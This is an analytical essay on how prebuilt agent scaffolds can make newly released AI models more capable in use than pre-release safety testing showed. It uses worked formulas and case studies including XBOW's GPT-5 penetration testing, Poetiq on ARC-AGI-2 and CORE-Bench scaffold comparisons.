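# Prebuilt scaffolding as a hidden capability overhang at model release

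## What a scaffold is and how it could hide capability at release

A scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around an AI language model that turns it into an agent, which can carry out a task in many steps. It gives the model instructions, tools such as a command line or a web browser, some form of memory, and a loop that keeps it working until the task ends. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both for writing software.

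AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before releasing them. Testing an agent also requires a scaffold, which the testers choose. On the day of release, firms and hobbyists put the model into many other scaffolds they already run. If some of those scaffolds bring out more ability than the testers' scaffold did, the model will immediately be more capable in use than it was in testing. People who study AI risk use the term "capability overhang" for ability that a model has but that has not yet been brought out.

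### From model to agent

A language model does little without a scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, describes the bare model as a system that takes in text and produces text, has no memory between calls, and stops after answering one prompt. It can write a request to use a tool, but another program has to carry out the request.

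*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the code. Codex first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the user's request. The model replies with a call to the shell tool, giving the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the call and the printed file to the prompt, and sends it all back to the model, whose next output can now depend on the file's contents. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message saying the diagram is in place, and Codex hands control back to the user. If the user complains that something is missing, Codex adds the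 complaint to the end of the same prompt and starts the loop again.

Without the scaffold, the same model given the same request could only have drawn a diagram of a project whose files it could not see.

A model can process only so many tokens (the word fragments in which it takes in and produces text) in one call, and the growing history of a job with hundreds of tool calls can exceed that limit. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied the parts of a simple coding scaffold across four models and 176 settings, and found that this kind of history management helped mostly by keeping runs from exceeding the limit. The agents behaved much as before but could run for longer, which helped more when the limit was tighter.

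Sources differ on exactly what counts as a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also count written skill guides, calls to other models, and procedures that sample several answers and take a vote. The term usually excludes changes inside the model, and AISafety.info, an introductory site, specifically excludes fine-tuning, which is further training of the model. Hugging Face prefers "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but admits that the makers of the main products ignore the distinction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, but uses "evaluation harness" for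 the system that hands out test tasks and grades the results. The evaluation scaffold is the scaffold in which testers run the model while it attempts those tasks.

Model developers build scaffolds for their own models, called native scaffolds. Independent firms sell others, such as the code editor Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. Many more are open source. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 public repositories for coding work alone. Hermes Agent, one of the most popular open-source scaffolds, dates from July 2025, so it predates every model released in 2026. It works with any developer's model, whereas Claude Code and Codex, according to Hugging Face, are tightly coupled to their own developers' models. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, read the source code of Hermes and three other open-source scaffolds, Pi,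 OpenCode and OpenClaw, and concluded that putting the same model in each makes four completely different agents.

### Elicitation and the meanings of "overhang"

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, whether through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or more computation. Testers do it because users will too. AISafety.info notes that once a model is public, people will inevitably build things around it to make it more powerful. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets the standard for elicitation at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear boundary because there is always some further way to improve the score. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic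 papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes the elicitation used.

A model can score much higher in one scaffold than in another. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, when run in a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Better software does not explain all of that difference, because the leading scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or computation and often had knowledge of the benchmark written into them.

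"Overhang" has a less settled meaning. In an older use, it refers to spare computing power. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software, so the first such system is soon followed by many others. Even this older sense varies, and a contributor to the forum discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed separate terms for overhangs before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

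OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It reports that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the same gap as value that people, businesses and countries fail to capture. On this view, the remedy is to give people wider access and training. This kind of underuse can exist alongside the safety problem. Most people may get less out of a model than its tests showed, while a few with good scaffolds get more, and misuse assessments need to account for those few.

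The safety sense of "capability overhang" goes back at least to 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had one and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities at release. The blogger Simon Willison preserved the remark. A later forum post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, argues that companies generally move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the last one. By the time a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, its untapped abilities may therefore be well beyond that level. The post is based on its writer's experience with open models and gives no measurements. One commenter guessed that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now brings out most of the abilities that were once untapped but easy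 to elicit.

Scaffold overhang is smaller than the quantity in that dispute. It counts only the part of the elicitation gap that scaffolds already existing on release day would close, so it excludes capabilities that nobody yet knows how to elicit.

### The scaffold overhang and the two jumps

Let C(M, S, b) be the score of model M in scaffold S with inference budget b, on a fixed set of tasks. The inference budget is the tokens, money or time an agent may use on a task. It has to be the same on both sides of a comparison, or a scaffold may score higher simply by using more of it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish "systems gain", which comes from scaffolds and similar additions, from "inference gain", which comes from more computation while the model runs. The 62.2% score on SWE-bench Verified may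 well combine the two.

Write N for the new model, O for the old one and E for the evaluation scaffold. Let B(M) be the highest score that model M reaches, at budget b, in any scaffold open to users when N comes out. Assume for simplicity that users could run E as well. Then:

- Scaffold overhang = B(N) − C(N, E, b)
- Measured jump = C(N, E, b) − C(O, E, b)
- Deployed jump = B(N) − B(O)

The overhang is the gap between a model's performance in the best available scaffold and its performance in the testers' scaffold. It cannot fall below zero, and it is zero when the testers already had the best scaffold. The measured jump is the improvement the testers see from the old model to the new one, and the deployed jump is the improvement available to users who pick the best scaffold for each model. Gundlach and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a system's top ability by running the model in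 several scaffolds and taking the best result.

Subtracting the measured jump from the deployed jump and rearranging gives:

deployed jump − measured jump = [B(N) − C(N, E, b)] − [B(O) − C(O, E, b)]

On the right stands the new model's overhang minus the old model's. Now suppose that one scaffold, P, is the best for both models. The equation becomes:

deployed jump − measured jump = [C(N, P, b) − C(N, E, b)] − [C(O, P, b) − C(O, E, b)]

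The first bracket is how much moving from E to P adds to the new model's score, and the second is how much it adds to the old model's. So the deployed jump exceeds the measured jump only if P helps the new model more than it helped the old one, no matter how much better P is than E.

A large overhang can therefore exist even when the size of the jump between models surprises no one. If P adds fifteen points to each model, users see the same improvement the testers saw, but from a higher starting point, and anyone who had run the old model in P could have predicted the new model's score by adding fifteen points to its test result. The overhang still matters where the absolute level of ability counts, as it does for the capability thresholds at which developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards. An overhang that grows between models is worse, because people who rely on experience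 with the old model will then underestimate the new one.

Goemans and colleagues argue that basic scaffolding additions bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex arrangements of many steps and tools can bring increasing returns. Wang's coding results illustrate diminishing returns, since a planning component raised the accuracy of weaker models but mainly cut costs for stronger ones. If testers left out a component like that and users had it, the jump in capability from a weaker model to a stronger one would be smaller in deployment than in testing.

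The same scaffold won't always suit both models. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a generalist to a specialist scaffold improved some models' scores and lowered others'. The first equation still holds when the best scaffolds differ, but B(N) and B(O) then come from different software, and the best scaffold for the new model may be one that did nothing for the old. The choice of scale also matters. A model that already solves nearly everything in E has almost no room to gain from P, however good P is. Gundlach and colleagues convert percentages to a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, because a point near the top often reflects a larger gain in ability than a point in the middle.

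### Four premises

The thesis that prebuilt scaffolds hide capability at release comes down to four claims, each of which can fail by itself:

1. Capable scaffolds exist before the new model does.
2. They work with the new model at once, with little or no change.
3. They raise its performance above what it reached in the evaluation scaffold.
4. The evaluators did not allow for this.

The existence of scaffolds is the easiest point to establish. Zaninotto's count shows this for coding, and Goemans and colleagues give examples from the search for software flaws. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown flaw. Goemans and colleagues also cite several outside groups that built systems for the same kind of search.

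It is less certain that a prebuilt scaffold will fit a new model immediately. Codex comes with separate instruction files for particular models, so even a native scaffold gets some adjustment when the model changes. According to Anthropic, teams with good automated tests can tune their prompts and move to a stronger model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. A lag of days would barely weaken the thesis, but a lag of many months would reduce it to the more ordinary point that people get better at using a model over time.

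The evidence on performance conflicts. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared native scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks and found no average advantage for either, with Claude Opus 4.8 or with GPT-5.5, though the margins of error allow for a difference of several points. Because both kinds of scaffold were capable, the result also doesn't show how far either would outperform a weak evaluation scaffold. Goemans and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that the underlying model limits what any scaffold can achieve. They accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. This doesn't weaken the thesis about release day, which concerns new frontier models.

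Evaluators can allow for better scaffolds by testing the model in the best one they can find, or by keeping a safety margin between the test result and the threshold. Capability stays hidden only if they do neither, or do too little. Goemans and colleagues doubt that testing before release can keep up, because performance depends heavily on finding the best scaffold and the developer may not find it in time. Part of their worry is about scaffolds that people invent after release, which no evaluator can test in advance. But a prebuilt scaffold is already in a public repository or a commercial product during the evaluation, so the testers could often have tried it.

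## How a scaffold built for older models works with a new one

How soon a prebuilt scaffold can run a new model well depends on how closely its builders fitted it to the old one. Much of a scaffold does work that any model needs, such as running commands and saving files. The rest corrects particular mistakes that earlier models kept making. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench. An agent often committed its changes to the project's history too early, so the grader received an empty patch (the file that lists the changes). Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. A newer model that never makes this mistake would gain nothing from the check, although keeping it would add little overhead.

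### The parts of a scaffold and what carries over

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds. Some run a fixed sequence of stages, while others search a tree of possible fixes. The number of tools ranges from none to 37. Despite these differences, the same few jobs recur across the scaffolds, and some carry over to a new model better than others.

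The model interface puts requests into the format that a developer's service accepts and turns the replies into text and tool calls. It carries over easily to a new model if it already supports that model's developer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 supported providers in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and seven in Alibaba's Qwen Code, but only Google in Google's Gemini CLI. The settings carry over less easily because the right values can change from one model to the next. These settings include how much the model should reason before it acts and whether the scaffold sends earlier reasoning back to it.

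General tools carry over best to new models. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 with only a command line and a text editor, and Claude Code still builds on those two tools. But builders do fit the names, descriptions and formats of tools to particular models. OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor, a code editor, gives each model the format it was trained on, because an unfamiliar format takes extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes.

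Context and memory management covers the agent's history and any documents it loads. The code for this works with any model, but the choice of what to load often reflects a weakness of older models. When Cursor's engineers first built their agent in late 2024, models were poor at finding the information they needed, so the engineers started each session by loading material such as the folder layout and relevant snippets of code. They have since removed most of this and let the model fetch information itself.

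The same part of a scaffold can also help a new model more than it helped the old one. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic let its models summarise their history so they could keep working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its budget for this was. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Testers who had dropped the larger budget because it didn't help Sonnet 4.5 would have underrated both later models. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since a larger budget lets a model work for longer.

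Planning components turn a request into a list of steps. Subagents are further model calls, each with a fresh context, that take on part of the job. The ability to start subagents remains useful with a new model, but the planned steps are often smaller than it needs because builders sized them for the old model. Longer instructions may not help much even when the model stays the same. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that more detailed prompts did not lead to better performance. The agents it covers include SWE-agent, which has a 350-character prompt, and OpenHands, which has a 5,602-character prompt that prescribes an eight-phase workflow.

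A checker that runs a project's automated tests works the same way with any model, but one that asks a model to judge the work needs tuning, and its value depends on how hard the job is. An engineer at Anthropic who used Claude to build whole applications found that a judging agent caught meaningful faults throughout the build when Opus 4.5 did the work. With Opus 4.6, the judge was unnecessary on jobs the model could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones.

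Retry and stopping rules limit how often an agent may repeat a step and how long it may run. These rules carry over to a new model, but their limits suit the old one. Cursor, for example, once capped how many tools a model could call in one turn. Such limits can reduce waste, since failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' tests. But a cap that limits a weak model's unproductive steps may also stop a strong model before it finishes the task.

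### A swap, step by step

The simplest way to move a scaffold to a new model is to change only the model's name. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends this when prompts are short and explicit and the work doesn't involve many tools, several agents or long tasks. Most agent scaffolds don't meet these conditions.

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a longer procedure. For example, a team moving a coding agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol first lists every place where its software depends on the model, including prompts, tool definitions, price tables, tests and the code that reads the model's replies.

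Next, the team works out which settings the old model was using. If the scaffold never specified a reasoning level, GPT-5.4 commonly ran without reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 defaults to medium. Switching models would then make the agent slower and more expensive. Its custom tools might also stop working, because OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface supports them with GPT-5.6 only when reasoning is off. So the team either sets reasoning to "none" or moves the agent to the newer interface.

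The team then runs the same tasks on the old and new models, with the same prompt and the same level of reasoning. It edits the prompt only to fix specific failures found in the logs, and makes the smallest change that fixes each one. It leaves new features, such as running several agents at once, for a separate test. OpenAI wrote these steps as instructions for an AI agent to follow at a user's request, so the team may not need to do much by hand.

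OpenAI gave more drastic advice for GPT-5.5. It told developers not to treat the model as a drop-in replacement, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It advised them to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job, because old prompts often specify the process in too much detail. A team that did this could still keep its tools, storage and control loop.

Firms with early access can tune a scaffold for a new model before release day. Heule and Katz describe spending weeks on this. Cursor's engineers start from the scaffold for the closest existing model, run tests to find where the new one makes mistakes, have colleagues use it, and adjust until they are happy to ship the model and scaffold together. Their customers can therefore have a tuned scaffold on the first day, while a hobbyist without early access starts with an untuned one. Safety testers working during those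 weeks may also have only an untuned scaffold.

### A worked example with one checker and one retry

Even a scaffold that fits both models equally well can change the apparent size of the jump between them. Take a task of n steps, where the model gets each step right with probability p and a single failure ruins the task. Without help, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. Now add a checker that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A step can succeed at once, or it can fail, trigger the checker and succeed on the retry, so its chance of success becomes:

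q = p + 0.8p(1 − p)

If p is 0.90 for the old model and 0.97 for the new one, then q is 0.972 and 0.993, respectively. The chances of success over a whole task are below, with the jumps calculated before rounding.

| Task and setup | Old model | New model | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, bare | 12% | 54% | 42 points |
| 20 steps, scaffolded | 57% | 87% | 31 points |
| 100 steps, bare | about 0% | 5% | 5 points |
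| 100 steps, scaffolded | 6% | 51% | 45 points |

Suppose testers run both models in a minimal scaffold with no checker, while users have the checker. On 20-step tasks, users see a smaller jump between models than testers measure, because the checker already prevented many of the old model's failures. On 100-step tasks, testers miss nearly all of the jump users see, because the checker does little for the old model at that length but takes the new one from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time. With these values of p, users see a larger jump than testers measure on every task of 28 steps or more.

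Half the time, the old model completes tasks of about 7 steps without the checker and 24 steps with it. For the new model, those lengths are about 23 and 103 steps. Testers who measured the new model only without the checker would therefore find roughly the performance that users of the old model already had with it.

The example assumes that steps are independent, but real errors can spread. Guo and colleagues warn that small errors compound over many steps. Heule and Katz report that failed tool calls stay in the context and worsen later decisions, although agents often correct themselves without any checker. The formula also gives a retry the same chance of success as the first attempt, which is probably too generous. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a model twice on a set of coding tasks, the two runs had the same outcome on 87.7% of them. If every task had had the average 30.5% chance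 of success, the runs would have agreed on only about 58%. The model mostly failed the same tasks again, so if steps behave like tasks, a retry will often fail too.

Allowing only one retry matters less. With unlimited retries, the new model's success over 100 steps would rise only from 51% to 54%, because the checker misses most of the remaining failures. The checker's quality matters far more. If it caught 40% of failures instead of 80%, success would drop from 51% to 16%. The example also ignores false alarms, where the checker rejects correct work.

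Reliable checkers take effort to build. The Anthropic engineer watched Claude find genuine faults, decide they were unimportant, and approve the work anyway. The judge's grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt. Scaffolding can also cost much more than in the example, where retries add at most 8% to the number of attempts and the checks add their own cost. The engineer's full scaffold, with a planner, a builder and a judge, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent on the same request for a video game maker. Only the scaffolded game responded to the controls, but this could be due to better organisation, more computation or both.

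### How swaps go wrong

A scaffold may contain workarounds for problems that a new model doesn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic's engineers called "context anxiety". They responded by periodically clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. When Anthropic ran the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared and the resets were "dead weight" that still added tokens, delay and complexity. Anthropic argues that such leftovers can also limit a new model's performance, but the drawbacks it describes in this case mainly concern efficiency.

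A scaffold may also split a task more finely than the new model needs. The application-building scaffold originally made Claude work in "sprints", one feature at a time, with a check after each. After Opus 4.6 was released, the Anthropic engineer removed the sprints and checked the work only after a full build. The new model then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The engineer judged the change on a few builds, without a benchmark. An earlier attempt to strip the scaffold back all at once had failed to match the original's performance, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. An old scaffold may contain both useful and useless parts, and its owner may not know which are which until after the swap.

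The most serious losses on record come from interfaces that don't match the model's training. OpenAI's reasoning models reason between tool calls, and a scaffold has to pass that reasoning back to them on later turns. When Cursor left it out for GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically for coding agents, performance on Cursor's own tests fell by 30%. OpenAI had found that the same omission lowered the general-purpose GPT-5's performance on SWE-bench by only 3%. The tests differ, but the results suggest that the omission can harm one model's performance far more than a closely related model's. The scaffold would still run without the reasoning, so its owner might blame the model for the poor results.

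The wording of a scaffold's instructions can also cause trouble. Cursor once told a Codex model to avoid wasting tokens, and the model sometimes stopped in the middle of ambitious tasks because it applied the instruction too strictly. Codex models could not talk to the user while working, and the final code improved after Cursor removed every instruction about doing so.

Each of these faults makes a prebuilt scaffold less effective on release day, which reduces the scaffold overhang. But evaluation scaffolds can have the same faults. If testers reuse one they built for an older model, and users have updated theirs, the overhang grows.

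### Thirty-five scaffold releases with one model

Scaffolds also change between model releases. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tracked five open-source coding scaffolds that first appeared between April and November 2025: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands CLI and Qwen Code. Each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's VS Code editor and 0.6 for GitHub's command-line tool. Those counts seem to include many test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases by February 2026, but the researchers found only 35 suitable ordinary releases to test, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3.

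The researchers ran all 35 releases with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that nobody could change the model during the study. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs. Of the 50 tasks, 20 were easy, 25 medium and 5 hard.

The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no statistically significant trend over time. Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and the best score came from one of the earliest. Chance explains part of that spread, because a score based on only 100 runs can easily move by a few points. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Prompts had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent the whole history back to the model.

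Ben Sghaier and colleagues also examined which kinds of change were associated with better or worse results. Releases with more work on new features tended to solve more tasks but cost more. Changes to the model interface and context management carried the most risk, although the correlations were modest. The project had more than 300 unit tests, as well as other kinds of tests, but none measured how well the agent solved tasks or how many tokens it used, so a release could pass them all and still make the agent worse.

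The flat trend suggests that safety testers won't necessarily underestimate a model if they use a version of a capable scaffold that is a few months old. Results varied between releases, which is a reason to try more than one version. But the study covers one scaffold and one fairly weak model, and the ten-minute limit may have penalised later releases, whose agents took more turns. Qwen Code's developers may also have tuned later releases for newer Qwen models, which could have improved the scaffold for those models while results with Qwen3-Next-80B stayed flat.

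## Cases where an existing scaffold met a new model

Between August 2025 and November 2026, several groups ran newly released models in more capable scaffolds than the official testers had used, and reported much better results. Some of those scaffolds predated the model entirely, while others only had some older parts. Comparing the measured jump with the deployed jump requires scores for both the old and the new model in both scaffolds, on the same tasks. Of the four cases here, only the one using CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, has all four scores.

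### XBOW and GPT-5

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which its agent tries to break into a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses the customer can fix. The scaffold was already in use before OpenAI released GPT-5. A coordinator directs agents that each specialise in one class of vulnerability and use tools XBOW designed for language models. Separate validators check every finding before XBOW reports it. Until August 2025, the scaffold ran on a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models.

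OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, came out on August 7 and names o3 as the predecessor of GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI found no improvement in hacking over o3, according to passages quoted in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Like o3, it failed every simulated attack on a larger network without help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk.

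Eight days after the system card, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had raised its agent's pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. The week before, the company had run the agent live at a security conference against real systems listed on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. When it repeated that run with GPT-5 as the only change, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities the earlier version had found, while the earlier version found only 23% of those the GPT-5 agent found. The median number of steps to a working attack fell from 24 to 17. False alarms fell from 18% to zero for one class of flaw, but for another, GPT-5 sometimes produced false findings that XBOW's validator accepted.

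These results don't measure the scaffold overhang. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini mix, and the two used different tasks. De Moor and Ziegler report no run of GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on XBOW's benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the 79% depends on the platform. GPT-5 may be better at XBOW's kind of task than at OpenAI's, and might have beaten the older mix in any scaffold. XBOW also wrote the benchmark and has a commercial interest in the claim that its platform made the difference.

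De Moor and Ziegler's remark that they "didn't get much joy out of o3" in their system is more suggestive. If o3 and GPT-5 performed equally well in OpenAI's scaffold but very differently in XBOW's, XBOW's scaffold helped GPT-5 more than o3, which is the condition for the deployed jump to exceed the measured jump. However, De Moor and Ziegler give no score for o3. They tentatively attribute GPT-5's success to its ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that gather information and act on it in one step. Early reasoning models had made the agent worse because they generated long theories about a target before inspecting it.

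### Poetiq and Gemini 3

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Poetiq, an AI company, built a scaffold that has a model write a program for the rule. The scaffold runs the program, checks the result, and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs, as The Decoder describes. The example pairs make checking easy, because a program that fails on any of them must be wrong.

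Poetiq had adapted the scaffold to these puzzles before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, the company integrated Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release. Poetiq announced its first results on November 20. ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit behind the benchmark, later verified that the scaffold scored 54% with Gemini 3 Pro, at about $31 a task.

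Gemini 3 Pro without the scaffold scored 31% at $0.81 a task. Poetiq's scaffold added 23 points but cost about 38 times as much, and the extra computation may account for much of the gain. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own mode for longer reasoning, is a better comparison. It scored 45% at $77.16 a task, so Poetiq's scaffold beat it by 9 points at 40% of the cost. Even testers who had used Google's most expensive mode would have underestimated what an outside company could do with the model that week.

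The evidence lacks a verified score for an older model in the same scaffold. Poetiq ran the scaffold with models from several developers and reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model also came out in November 2025. ARC Prize describes it as a new finding that outside developers can meaningfully improve reliability by adding loops of this kind to models such as Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5. If the loops did little for earlier models, the overhang grew with this generation, but ARC Prize gives no figures that would test this.

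Poetiq's case is strong evidence that a scaffold can be ready for a model before the model exists. The Decoder reports that the company later ran the same system with GPT-5.2 without model-specific changes. But ARC Prize says the scaffolds of this type it has seen are limited to one domain, and few jobs come with worked examples that can be used to catch wrong answers automatically. Poetiq's lead was also short-lived. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 on its own in July 2026.

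### CORE-Bench and Claude Opus 4.5

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce particular results from a published scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. At its hardest level, which has 45 tasks, the agent has to install the right software and work out how to run the code with no instructions beyond the README. The same research team also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models in a common scaffold. For CORE-Bench, that scaffold was CORE-Agent, which the team had built to make swapping models easy.

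Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code. The team checked this over three days and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. It gives scores for four models in both scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain from Claude Code |
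|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | almost −10 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 36 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 14 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 18 points |

This is enough to calculate both jumps, with CORE-Agent as the evaluation scaffold and Claude Code as the alternative open to users. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5:

- Measured jump = 42 − 51 = −9 points
- Deployed jump = 78 − 51 = 27 points

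The deployed jump uses CORE-Agent's 51% for Opus 4.1 because that was the older model's best score. The scaffold overhang was therefore zero for Opus 4.1 and 36 points for Opus 4.5, and this increase equals the difference between the two jumps. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have concluded that the new model was worse than the old one at this work, although it was much better in the best scaffold.

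The effect was much weaker for the Sonnet models. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, scores rose 11 points with CORE-Agent and 15 with Claude Code. Claude Code substantially raised both models' scores, so testers who used only CORE-Agent would have underestimated each model but estimated the improvement almost correctly. The 4-point difference is about two tasks out of 45, which could easily be chance.

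The team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic had tuned the 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The post doesn't report what each run cost, so Claude Code may also have used a larger inference budget. The post also doesn't specify which version of Claude Code the team used. Claude Code existed before Opus 4.5, but Anthropic could have updated it for the new model.

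Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose to 95% after the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task. This score isn't comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, which was measured before the corrections.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went on to correct 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. With ten new tasks, the revised benchmark has 39. They ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the scaffold from the model's own developer (Claude Code or Codex), and in the independent scaffold OpenCode:

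| Model | CORE-Agent | Native scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code shrank from 36 points to fewer than 8, a gap of three tasks, which is well within the margin of error. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent scored higher than Claude Code. The measured jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent was about 18 points, but the deployed jump was about 10, because users of the older model already had the better scaffold. This is the opposite of the result for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. CORE-Agent's perfect score with Opus 4.6 is more surprising because the Claude models could reason before acting in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

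The original 36-point gap is therefore weaker evidence about Opus 4.5 than it first seemed. Faulty tasks may have produced part of it, for instance, if one scaffold led the model to use the shortcuts more often. Neither of the team's explanations fits the later results well. If CORE-Agent's instructions held back stronger models, they should have held back Opus 4.6 too, and if Anthropic's tuning were decisive, Claude Code should have kept its lead.

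The gap was far larger for GPT-5.4, which scored almost 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex at the same reasoning level. OpenCode recovered most of that gap, so GPT-5.4 didn't need OpenAI's own scaffold to do well. Some of what went wrong with CORE-Agent is visible in the logs. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault on the same task in the same scaffold, but repaired the links and solved it. Across all the logs, agents that fixed the cause of an error succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Codex runs used direct fixes 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent runs only 49%.

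The study doesn't include an older GPT model in CORE-Agent, so it can't show whether this overhang was new with GPT-5.4. It does show that a poorly matched scaffold can badly distort a comparison between models. The much older GPT-5 scored 84.6% in Codex, so comparing that with GPT-5.4's score in CORE-Agent would make the newer model look 33 points worse.

Nadgir and colleagues also found that scaffolds with equal scores can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. With Opus 4.5, every task was solved by at least one of the three scaffolds, and the same was true of GPT-5.4. A user who could recognise a correct answer might therefore do better by trying several scaffolds than by using only the best one, although some of that benefit would come from having more attempts.

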